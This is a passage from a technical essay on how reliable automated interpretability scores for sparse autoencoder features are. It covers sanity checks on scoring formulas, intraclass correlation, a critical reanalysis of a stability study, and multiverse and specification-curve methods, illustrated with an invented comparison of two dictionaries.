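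They ran two tests on 18 such formulas, each starting from the correct labels for a neuron. The missing labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A good formula should give a lower score after either change. To pass a test, a formula's score had to fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90 per cent of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations. The table shows how often some of the scores fell by that much in the real models.

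| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) | 96% | 99% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy, as in detection | 99% | 54% |
| Inverse AUC, as in clarity and responsiveness | 53% | 100% |
| Inverse AUPRC, as in purity | 99% | 96% |

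The "inverse" versions use the activation to predict whether the explanation fits. Only five formulas passed every test: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs that are both active and labelled divided by the number that are either. Inverse AUPRC was borderline, failing only in simulations where the concept was present in half of the inputs, so that doubling the labels covered every input.

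Most failures happen because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs and the labels match it exactly. After the labels double, all the activating inputs still have one, and so does a share $p/(1-p)$ of the inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy becomes

$$\mathrm{BA}=1-\frac{p}{2(1-p)} .$$

When half of the inputs an explanation labels as active are actually inactive, the score falls from 1 to 0.94 for a feature active on a tenth of inputs, but only to 0.9995 for one active on a thousandth. F1 falls to 0.67 in both cases, because it depends on the share of labelled inputs that are active, which is one half however rare the feature is.

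Detection needs more than a new formula, because the sample matters just as much. Correlation, for example, passes on all inputs but fails on a mixture of the strongest and random ones. F1 would have the same problem if the analyst calculated it from 100 activating and 100 random inactive passages, because hardly any of the random passages would carry an extra label. But balanced accuracy can expose a broad explanation if the inactive passages are near misses.

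The checks also have a gap in how they test purity. The missing labels test removes labels at random, which leaves some of the strongest activations unlabelled and lowers purity. When an explanation is written from the strongest examples, the missing labels are on weak activations instead, and purity can stay at 1.00, as it did for "the word 'tide'". This is consistent with the claims of Oikarinen and colleagues, who present the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

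A score that fails a check can still be useful. A second experiment used neurons with known concepts and measured how consistently each formula ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect result. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and AUPRC 0.84. F1 and balanced accuracy were only slightly lower, at 0.81 and 0.80, but correlation on the mixed sample scored only 0.66. Balanced accuracy may do well here because most of the incorrect explanations describe unrelated concepts, which random text is enough to rule out.

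### How many scores remain

Five of the 18 formulas pass the sanity checks: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. For ranking features, the choice narrows to correlation, AUPRC and F1, because cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation and IoU always gives the same order as F1 ($\mathrm{IoU}=\mathrm{F1}/(2-\mathrm{F1})$). For comparing dictionaries, F1 and IoU are still separate options, because averaging over features can reverse the order. For example, two features with F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.20 average 0.60, lower than a pair that both score 0.62, but their average IoU is 0.56, higher than the other pair's 0.45.

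These three formulas work as intended only on a representative sample of text, which must be large if the feature is rare. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain no activation 90 per cent of the time. An analyst can sample activating passages separately and weight the results back to their true frequency, but would still need thousands of inactive passages to estimate how often the explanation wrongly fits. Using near misses reduces the number needed, but the analyst must again decide how near they should be.

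Comparing dictionaries also requires a rule for averaging scores across features, and the usual rule counts every feature equally. Zhang and Wang argue for giving more weight to features that account for a larger share of the total activation. Across the dictionaries they evaluated, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, contributed a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input. The features with the largest shares were also systematically less interpretable, so an unweighted average overstates how interpretable the features an analyst will meet most often are.

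Three formulas, two levels (passage or token) and two scorers give 12 ways to score an explanation, even without counting the choices of near misses and averaging. The earlier count of 864 specifications included only eight. The checks remove bad options but also add good ones that few pipelines use. Stating the claim precisely removes more options. An analyst who wants to know which word activates a feature needs a token-level score, which leaves six of the 12. An analyst who wants features for steering needs an intervention score instead, because all 12 measure activation.

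## How much of a score belongs to the feature

Suppose feature 4,127 gets a detection score of 0.80 in one run and 0.60 in the next, when only the passages change. Part of each score then comes from the passages rather than the feature. An analyst who wants to pick out the best-explained features needs scores with high reliability, the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result.

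*Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) distinguishes absolute reliability, which depends only on the size of the measurement error, from relative reliability, which compares the error with how much the measured things really differ. In relative terms, an error of 0.05 in a detection score is small if features' true scores range from 0.5 to 1, but large if nearly all of them lie between 0.60 and 0.65.

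The distinction explains how an average can be stable when a ranking is not. Krajcsi's example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The effect is easy to find even in a small sample because most people slow down. But they slow down by similar amounts, so a second test often ranks them differently.

### Three measures of stability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures relative reliability. It is the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

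$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the features' lasting scores and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error. Take three features, each scored in two draws. The last column is a different second draw, in which every score is 0.3 lower.

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 2, all scores 0.3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
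| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

To estimate the ICC from $k$ draws, let $B$ be $k$ times the variance of the features' average scores, and let $W$ be the average variance of a feature's own scores. Then

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{B-W}{B+(k-1)W}.$$

For the first two columns, $B=0.045$ and $W=0.0033$, so the ICC is 0.86. With the lower second draw, $B$ is still 0.045 but $W$ rises to 0.048, and the ICC falls to −0.04. The features have the same order and the same gaps in both cases, but the second ICC suggests that the scores reflect no stable differences between them.

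This version is the one-way ICC, and it assumes that no draw raises or lowers all the scores together. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that the one-way ICC is misleading when that assumption fails. Two other versions allow for a common shift. The agreement ICC counts the shift as unwanted variance and gives 0.29 for the shifted example, while the consistency ICC removes it and gives 0.80. Liljequist et al. advise calculating all three, because a gap between the agreement and consistency ICCs reveals a shift. An ICC is usually labelled poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above that, but the value needed depends on the use.

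Top-k overlap lift measures whether two runs pick the same best features. The overlap of two lists is the number of features they share divided by the number of different features in both together. Two random lists of $k$ features from a pool of $N$ share $k^2/N$ on average, which gives a chance overlap of

$$\frac{k^2/N}{2k-k^2/N}=\frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

Two random top-ten lists from 100 features would have an expected overlap of about 10/190, or 0.053, where overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. If the real lists share four features, their overlap is 4/16 = 0.25, and the lift is 0.25/(10/190) = 4.75. A lift of 1 means that the lists overlap no more than random ones would.

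Variance decomposition divides the variation in scores among its sources. Suppose average scores are 0.70 and 0.68 with two explainers on web text, and 0.60 and 0.58 with the same explainers on code. The corpus moves the average 0.05 above or below the overall mean of 0.64, and the explainer moves it 0.01. Squaring these gives variances of 0.0025 and 0.0001, so the corpus accounts for 96 per cent of the variation and the explainer for 4 per cent.

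This arithmetic covers only changes that affect all features alike. If feature A scores 0.8 on the first draw and 0.4 on the second, while feature B scores 0.4 and then 0.8, both features average 0.6 and so do both draws. All the variation is then in the interaction, meaning the effect of the draw depends on the feature.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

In July 2026 van der Ben and colleagues published the most systematic test so far of how stable interpretability scores are. They studied the small model Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, with about 250 features in most comparisons. Each time, they used Gemini Flash to calculate simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores.

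Each comparison changed one thing. The first changed the source of the text, which was the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code. The second changed the passages, using five random draws of ten from a feature's 100 strongest. The third changed the explainer, with Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini explaining the same features from the same passages. For the fourth, Gemini Flash rewrote each explanation in three ways without changing its meaning. The last compared the standard SAE described earlier with a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text (160 per token on average), and a Matryoshka SAE trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

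Detection scores depended heavily on the draw. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) across draws was 0.178 on Pythia and 0.071 on Apertus, so lasting differences between features accounted for only 18 and 7 per cent of the variance. The ICC was negative for simulation and purity. Detection scores depended much less on the explainer, with ICCs of 0.747 and 0.846. Rewording also had a fairly small effect on simulation, detection and purity, with ICCs of about 0.86, 0.82 and 0.65, but the ICC for fuzzing was only 0.24.

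The next table gives the lift for top-ten lists, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.7, 1.0 | 4.3, 9.2 | 2.8, 1.7 | 3.9, 4.6 |
| Draw | 0.8, 1.0 | 2.1, 1.0 | 6.2, 4.5 | 1.7, 2.2 |
| Explainer | 12.2, 6.1 | 2.6, 6.1 | 8.6, 8.6 | 20.8, 3.8 |
| Wording | 28.2, 43.8 | 42.9, 43.8 | 9.3, 12.1 | 42.9, 30.2 |

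Across draws, two top-ten lists for detection shared on average about 0.8 features on Pythia and 0.6 on Apertus, compared with 0.4 and 0.6 for random lists. An analyst who kept the ten best features from one draw would find nearly all of them missing from the next draw's top ten. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the lists as near chance across both corpora and draws. Across corpora, this is true for simulation, but detection lists overlapped well beyond chance. Some of the remaining disagreement between corpora may be legitimate, since a feature can be tied to one kind of text.

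They also divided the variance among the five sources. The table gives percentages from the paper's appendix, again with Pythia first.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

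Architecture accounts for 0 to 15 per cent of the variance. The body of the paper attributes 59 per cent of the simulation variance on Pythia to the draw, but the appendix reports 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 46 to 54. The two figures can't both be right, though the draw is the largest source of variance in either case.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices together matter more than architecture. They find that detection is the most stable score, that fuzzing is unreliable throughout, and that scores for individual features are unstable even when the averages are stable. They warn that a comparison of SAEs from different papers may reflect differences between the pipelines rather than between the SAEs.

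### A shift in every feature at once

The average scores in the paper's appendix cast doubt on some of these results. If each draw were an independent random selection for every feature, the average over about 239 Pythia features should hardly change between draws. Simulation scores within a draw have a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.35, so the standard error of the average is about 0.02, but the five averages range from −0.124 to 0.522.

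| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

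The two models show almost the same pattern. Their dictionaries and features differ, so bad luck with the passages for particular features could not explain it. Something about the draw itself must have affected every feature in both models. The shift also appears only in simulation and purity, the two scores that use the size of the activations. Detection and fuzzing, which depend only on whether a feature or token is active, hardly changed.

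One possible cause is the random seed. If the code reset the same seed for every feature, draw 3 would always take passages at the same ranks, say the 2nd, 17th and 40th strongest. A high correlation is easier to get when those ranks cover a wide range of activations. This can't be the whole explanation, because useless predictions should have an average correlation of about zero, and draw 5 is well below that on both models. The order in which the scorer read the passages may also have had an effect. The published code could settle the question.

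Whatever the cause, the shift makes the one-way ICC unsuitable, and that is the version van der Ben and colleagues used for draws. They chose it because each draw is a fresh random sample, which would have been reasonable if nothing had moved all the scores together. With a shift of variance $\sigma_d^2$ between draws, Liljequist and colleagues show that the one-way formula estimates

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2-\sigma_d^2/k}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2-\sigma_d^2/k}.$$

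For simulation on Pythia, the averages in the table give $\sigma_d^2\approx0.057$, so $\sigma_d^2/k\approx0.011$ with five draws. The variance of scores within a draw, $\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2$, averages about 0.072. Even if the differences between features' scores had been the same in every draw, so that $\sigma_e^2$ was zero, the one-way ICC would have been only about 0.061/0.118 = 0.52.

By the same formula, the reported ICC can be negative only if $\sigma_f^2$ is below about 0.011, which is less than 16 per cent of 0.072. The consistency ICC, which removes the shift, would therefore still be under 0.16. For purity, the limit is about 0.13. The negative values make these scores look more unreliable than they are, but a correct analysis would still class them as poor. The detection ICC of 0.178 needs no such correction, because the detection averages hardly changed.

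The shift also affects the paper's most striking example. Pythia's feature 2208 got nearly the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the changes to noise in the scoring passages. Subtracting each draw's average score across features leaves 0.05, 0.46, −0.02, −0.09 and −0.05, so the feature scored about as well as the average feature in every draw except the second.

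The average scores were stable across draws for detection and fuzzing, but not for simulation. An analyst who used simulation to score two identical dictionaries, one with draw 3 and the other with draw 5, would have found a gap of 0.65 between them. By comparison, the largest gap between architectures on Pythia was 0.15.

### What the variance shares compare

The variance model that the paper states for a score $s$ is

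$$s=\mu+\alpha_{\text{feature}}+\beta_{\text{corpus}}+\gamma_{\text{draw}}+\delta_{\text{explainer}}+\epsilon_{\text{architecture}},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. It has no term for wording, although the results give wording a share. It also has no feature-by-draw term, so it can't represent one feature rising while another falls. That is exactly what happens when a ranking changes. The feature term is in the equation but not in the table of results, where the other five sources add up to about 100 per cent. The percentages are therefore shares of the variation from those five sources, and the table does not show how large that is beside the differences between features.

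On Pythia, average simulation scores were 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76 for the three architectures, and between 0.57 and 0.71 for the four corpora. Architecture changed the average at least as much as the corpus did, yet its share is 2 per cent and the corpus's is 38. The most likely reason is that the shares also include changes in individual features' scores. The same features can rise and fall across corpora, which adds to the corpus's share. Different SAEs have different features that can't be matched, so architecture can contribute only through the averages. If this explanation is right, the two shares are not a fair comparison of architecture and corpus.

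The largest share for architecture, 15 per cent for detection on Apertus, has another problem. In the comparison of architectures, the BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.70 and the other two averaged 0.62. The same BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.62 in the comparison of explainers, although the paper describes both as using the same corpus, explainer, scorer and rule for choosing passages. Only the random selection of features should have differed, and with about 250 features that could not plausibly move the average by 0.08. Some other difference between the experiments therefore changed the average as much as architecture did.

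Even a correct decomposition would answer only part of the question. Suppose a new corpus lowers all scores by 0.1. Dictionaries scored on different corpora in two papers then can't be compared. This is van der Ben and colleagues' main concern, and the evidence supports it. But if both dictionaries are scored on the same corpus in one paper, the comparison is unaffected because both scores fall by the same amount. That comparison would be at risk if there were an interaction, with one dictionary winning on the Pile and the other on Wikipedia. Measuring the interaction requires scoring every architecture with every version of the pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues tested different pipelines on only one architecture and compared architectures using only one pipeline, so their results can't show how often the winner would change.

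### Short tests and tied scores

Many of the low figures come from very short tests. Detection used ten activating and ten inactive sentences per feature, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. Within a draw, the standard deviation between Pythia features was only about 0.055, so the typical difference between two features was about one answer. The detection error was also only about 0.05. The ICC was low mainly because the features differed so little on this test.

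Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature instead of 20. If all the error comes from the choice of passages, ten times as many would raise the ICC from 0.178 to about 0.68 on Pythia, and from 0.071 to about 0.43 on Apertus. Scores from longer tests should therefore be more stable than those van der Ben and colleagues found, though their reliability may still not be good.

Fuzzing had even less room to show differences. Its averages were all between 0.51 and 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5, and a test on which almost every feature scores near chance can't rank them reliably. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of about 0.76, so fuzzing may be unreliable only in this version.

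Simulation was also a short test because, according to the printed prompt, the scorer rates each passage once instead of rating every token. Ten passages of 32 tokens would give up to 320 pairs of values to correlate if every token were rated, but only ten if each passage were rated once. When the true correlation is 0.2, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.32 with ten independent pairs and 0.05 with 320. If the scorer did rate only ten passages at a time, chance would explain most of the spread in simulation scores within a draw. A token-by-token test might be much more reliable, so the results should not count against simulation in its original form.

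Short tests also produce ties, which make top-ten lists hard to interpret. The two explainers' detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.747, yet their top-ten lists shared only one feature (a lift of 2.6). Their top-20 lists shared six. Detection scores can take only 21 values, and most features had one of the same three or four scores, so many features must have tied for the last places on the lists. The features included would then depend on how the software orders ties.

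The explainer figures are probably too favourable in another way, because both explainers read the same passages and the scorer apparently tested their explanations on the same sentences. If those sentences were easy for one feature, both of its scores would be high, and the ICC would count this luck as a lasting property of the feature. The figure of 0.747 therefore shows that the choice between these two explainers matters little once the passages are fixed, not that three quarters of a detection score is due to the feature.

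Rare features may have made the draws even less stable. Nearly half of the Pythia features that were active in the Pile sample had fewer than ten activating passages, too few for one draw, let alone a pool of 100. Unless the draws used features that were active much more often, many pools must have been far smaller than 100 or padded with text that did not activate the feature.

Similar explanations can receive different scores, as feature 2208 shows, but the paper's measure of similarity is also weak. It converts each explanation to a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 for a perfect match. Pythia explanations had an average similarity of 0.89 across draws and 0.84 across corpora. But the explanations for one Apertus feature averaged 0.81 even though they described titles and headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly language. Explanations can therefore average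 0.84 and still differ greatly in meaning.

Other studies suggest that rankings can be more stable than this. Chen scored the same features on two sets of passages cut from text in different ways, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. *C²R* tested a change of scorer, which Van der Ben and colleagues did not, by replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5. For each type of SAE tested, the two models' scores for a sample of 128 features had a correlation between 0.81 and 0.94. The scores clearly depended on more than which of the two models produced them, although both models came from one company and a correlation would not reveal whether one was harsher on every feature.

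Noise is also a problem for SAE evaluations that do not depend on explanations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran the measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests, on an unchanged SAE with new random seeds, and also tested them on artificial SAEs whose correct scores were known. Two measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one kind of check at their usual settings, and Chanin advises against using them.

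### How many draws to average

Averaging several draws is the simplest remedy for unreliable scores. If errors in different draws are independent, averaging $m$ of them divides the error variance by $m$ and leaves the lasting differences between features unchanged. The reliability of the average is then

$$R=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2/m}=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the ICC of a single draw. This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving it for the number of draws gives

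$$m=\frac{R(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-R)}.$$

Detection on Pythia needs 14 draws ($3\times0.822/0.178\approx13.9$) to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. Detection on Apertus needs 40 ($3\times0.929/0.071\approx39.3$). Reaching 0.5 would take 5 draws on Pythia and 14 on Apertus.

The number of model calls is manageable for a small study. Detection needs two calls per feature in each draw, one to explain and one to score, so 14 draws for each of 239 features would take about 6,700 calls. Van der Ben and colleagues made roughly a thousand calls an hour. At that rate, 14 draws for every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would take about 19 days, although an analyst could run many calls at once.

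Averaging also helps in essay marking. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* reports ICCs between 0.24 and 0.78 for single ratings, depending on the essay topic and the set of essays, and typically higher values for averaged ratings. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* followed more than 250 people through a series of cognitive tasks. Reliability improved with the number of trials, but faster for some tasks than others, and some tasks may need more than one session to give results that hold over time. Averaging many trials from one sitting does not remove the effect of anything unusual about that day.

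When passages are repeatedly drawn from one pool, the average score approaches the feature's score for that pool, but a new sample of text could give a different result. For example, forty draws of ten passages from a pool of 100 use each passage about four times. Drawing fresh passages from a large corpus each time avoids this problem.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from draw to draw. If every draw shows the explainer just the strongest passages, the average will favour narrow explanations as much as a single draw does. More draws from the Pile won't show how a feature behaves on code, and a scorer that is bad at judging code will stay bad at it. Averaging over several corpora or scorers makes the score depend less on any one of them, but it doesn't remove errors they all share, and the analyst still has to decide which to include and how to weight them.

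In van der Ben and colleagues' design, each draw produces a new explanation, so the average over 14 draws measures how well the pipeline tends to explain the feature, not how good any one explanation is. An analyst needs this average to rank features or compare dictionaries. Someone who wants to know whether a particular explanation is right should keep that explanation and average its scores over many sets of test passages.

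### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a Stability Check before they treat scores as evidence about an SAE, repeating the evaluation several times while changing one factor. They recommend varying the draw by default, because it takes the least effort to repeat and is often the least stable factor. The scores pass if their ICC is at least 0.5 and their top-k lift is at least 2. Scores that fail either test should be used cautiously, if at all, for comparisons between papers. Passing is a minimum condition and does not guarantee that the scores are valid.

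They add a checklist of five things to report:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and the rule for choosing them
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the lift.

The checklist would have prevented some of the confusion, and following it takes almost no effort. It should also include the scorer and its exact prompt, the number and type of scoring passages, and the average score for each draw. Readers would need the prompt to notice that a simulation score was not token by token, and they would need the averages to notice a shift like the one in van der Ben and colleagues' own data.

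The Stability Check needs more changes. For the ICC, a researcher should calculate the agreement and consistency versions as well as the one-way version, because scores that keep their order can fail if they all shift together. The threshold for lift is too low for short lists. With 248 features, two top-ten lists that share only one feature have a lift of 2.6 and pass, although the other nine features have changed. The highest possible lift also depends on the number of features. It is 19 for top-ten lists from 100 features and 48.6 for top-ten lists from 248. The number of shared features, reported next to the number expected by chance, would be easier to understand.

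The ICC is also the wrong test for comparing the averages of two dictionaries. Detection on Pythia fails the check with an ICC of 0.178, but its average over 239 features has a standard error of about 0.004. A difference of 0.02 between two dictionaries scored in the same way would be more than three times the standard error of that difference. To compare averages, the researcher should repeat the whole evaluation for both dictionaries and check how much the difference changes.

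## Testing a conclusion across all defensible pipelines

An analyst can compare two dictionaries under every defensible combination of choices to find out how often changing the pipeline changes the winner. Psychologists and statisticians developed two ways of doing this, multiverse analysis and specification curve analysis, after seeing how many false positives flexible analysis had produced.

### Running every version of an analysis

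Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the first method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They point out that researchers rarely analyse raw data. They exclude some of it, combine variables and divide people into groups, and each reasonable set of choices produces a slightly different dataset with its own result. A multiverse analysis reports all of these results, in five steps:

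1. State the claim precisely enough for a single analysis to support or contradict it.
2. List the decisions between the raw data and the result, with the defensible options for each.
3. Combine the options in every possible way and remove combinations that make no sense.
4. Run the analysis for every remaining combination.
5. Report all the results together with the choices behind them.

Steegen et al. took as their example a study of 275 women, which had found that single women were less religious on the fertile days of their menstrual cycle and women in relationships more religious (p = 0.012). They identified decisions that the researchers could have made differently and, where possible, took the alternatives from the same group's other papers, which defined the fertile days in several ways. The options gave 180 combinations, but 60 were inconsistent because they used one measure of cycle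 length to estimate a woman's cycle and another to decide whom to exclude. Only seven of the remaining 120 gave a significant result. In a follow-up study of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations did.

For the follow-up, Steegen et al. printed every p-value in a grid arranged by the choices behind it. Much of the variation came from how they classified one survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and reduced the two multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations, which they call deflating the multiverse. An interpretability researcher could do the same by stating a claim more precisely or by improving a score.

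Bell and colleagues, who brought the method to machine learning, show why an analyst should vary choices together. They trained image classifiers with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of images a model processes before each update). Each setting on its own correlated only weakly with accuracy on new images (0.08 and −0.2). But accuracy held up when the two settings rose together and dropped when either was too large for the other, a pattern that averaging over each setting separately would have hidden.

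To avoid running everything, they fitted a statistical model to the results so far, then chose the next runs to reduce the model's uncertainty as much as possible. An analyst with 864 pipelines could do the same, or run a random subset.

Some combinations will fail. In the same experiment, 9 of 224 training runs did not converge, and 115 others fit their training data too poorly to be included. Linde and colleagues argue that researchers should report such failures, which published papers usually leave out. In an interpretability pipeline, such failures include an explainer declining to answer or a scorer replying in the wrong format.

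### The specification curve and its test

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) added a plot and a significance test. The plot orders the results of all specifications from smallest to largest, with marks under each result showing which options produced it. If an option strongly affects the result, its marks cluster at one end.

Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths because people take them less seriously. Four published critiques had each argued for a different analysis. The team counted 1,728 reasonable specifications. Of these, 1,704 estimated more deaths for feminine names, but only 37 of those estimates were statistically significant. Each side could therefore have cited many reasonable analyses, though the critics had nearly 1,700 to choose from and the original researchers only 37.

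The test measures how unusual the whole curve would be if the names made no difference. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between name and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. They repeated this 500 times. For each curve they calculated three summaries: the median effect, the share of results with the same sign, and the share that were significant and had that sign. The p-value for each summary is the proportion of shuffled datasets in which it was at least as extreme as in the real data. The next table gives the results for the hurricanes and for a field experiment in which employers received fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names.

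| Summary | Feminine names and deaths | Black names and callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) |
| Predicted sign | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) |
| Predicted sign and significant | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |

All 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for Black names, but the p-value for getting the same sign in all of them is 0.125. If the specifications were independent, the chance of 90 matching signs would be $2\times0.5^{90}$, which is practically zero. But they use only three sets of applications (those with men's names, those with women's names, and both together), so a chance pattern in the data can give many of them the same sign. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so a p-value of 0.125 means that all 90 signs also matched in about a quarter of the shuffled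 datasets. The evidence for discrimination comes from the size of the effects and the number that were significant.

A standard formula shows how much information correlated results contain. If $n$ results have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is about as precise as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With a correlation of 0.3, 48 specifications are worth about three.

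*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) treats specifications as a fixed list that researchers draw up, not a random sample, so the share supporting a claim cannot be interpreted directly as a probability. A finding that holds in 65 per cent of specifications is not 65 per cent likely to be true, because someone who thought of more specifications favouring one conclusion would get a different percentage from the same data.

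Resampling accounts for correlated results because every artificial dataset goes through the same specifications. It can also work when the specifications are faulty. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, the published version of the working paper, simulated five analyses that each gave a false positive more than 40 per cent of the time because the data violated their assumptions. The joint test, using a related resampling method called bootstrapping, gave a false positive about 5 per cent of the time.

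### Shuffling dictionary labels over features

The same test works for a claim that dictionary A scores higher than dictionary B. Suppose the analyst has sampled 240 features from each dictionary and scored each one under all 48 specifications. For specification $s$, the difference is

$$d_s=\frac{\bar x_{A,s}-\bar x_{B,s}}{\mathrm{SD}_s},$$

where $\bar x_{A,s}$ and $\bar x_{B,s}$ are the average scores and $\mathrm{SD}_s$ is the standard deviation of feature scores within a dictionary. Dividing by it puts the scores on a common scale. A gap of 0.05 would have been about one standard deviation for detection on van der Ben and colleagues' short test, but a small fraction of one for simulation.

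The analyst then shuffles the labels A and B among the 480 features. Each feature keeps its own 48 scores, which preserves the correlations between specifications. The analyst recalculates the 48 differences and the three summaries, repeats both steps a few thousand times, and counts how often each summary is at least as extreme as the one from the original labels. This needs no further calls to a language model, because the scores already exist.

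The test assumes that, if the dictionaries were equally interpretable, any feature could as easily have come from either one. Near-duplicate features make this assumption less plausible because they are not independent evidence.

The result also applies only to these two dictionaries. Training another SAE with a new random seed would produce different features, and shuffling features does not account for that variation. To compare the training methods themselves, the analyst should train several SAEs with each method and shuffle the method labels across whole dictionaries. With three SAEs per method, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With five per method, there are 252 ways, and the smallest p-value is about 0.008.

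A significant result does not mean that the claim holds in every specification, because the test's null hypothesis is that the dictionaries do not differ at all. A real difference on detection alone could be enough to reject it. Conversely, real differences in opposite directions could cancel in the median. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, part of the documentation for the specr software package, explains that the package's developers long hesitated to include the test because it was so unclear when joint inference is appropriate.

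### An invented comparison with 48 specifications

In an invented example, an analyst wants to know whether dictionary A scores higher than dictionary B. The analyst uses two text collections (web text and Wikipedia), three rules for selecting examples (the strongest, a random selection, and some from across the range) and two explainers, X and Y. These choices give 12 ways to produce explanations. The analyst scores each set of explanations with four methods (detection, simulation, purity and fuzzing), which gives 48 specifications.

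Eight points along the specification curve might look like this, with differences in standard deviations:

| Place in the curve | A minus B | Score | Text | Examples | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | fuzzing | Wikipedia | strongest | Y |
| 9 | −0.14 | purity | web | random | X |
| 17 | −0.01 | simulation | Wikipedia | random | Y |
| 18 | 0.01 | fuzzing | web | across the range | X |
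| 25 | 0.08 | purity | web | strongest | X |
| 32 | 0.14 | detection | Wikipedia | strongest | Y |
| 40 | 0.22 | simulation | web | across the range | X |
| 48 | 0.35 | detection | web | across the range | Y |

The curve crosses zero between places 17 and 18, so A is ahead in 31 specifications and B in 17. The modal share, the fraction of specifications that give the most common conclusion, is 31/48 = 0.65. The flip rate is the fraction of pairs of specifications that lead to different conclusions. There are $48\times47/2=1{,}128$ pairs, and $31\times17=527$ of them disagree, so the flip rate is 0.47. An even split would give the maximum, 0.51, so on this measure the result is nearly as unstable as possible.

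Separating the results by score gives a different impression.

| Score | A ahead | B ahead | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation | 9 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Purity | 6 | 6 | 0.55 |
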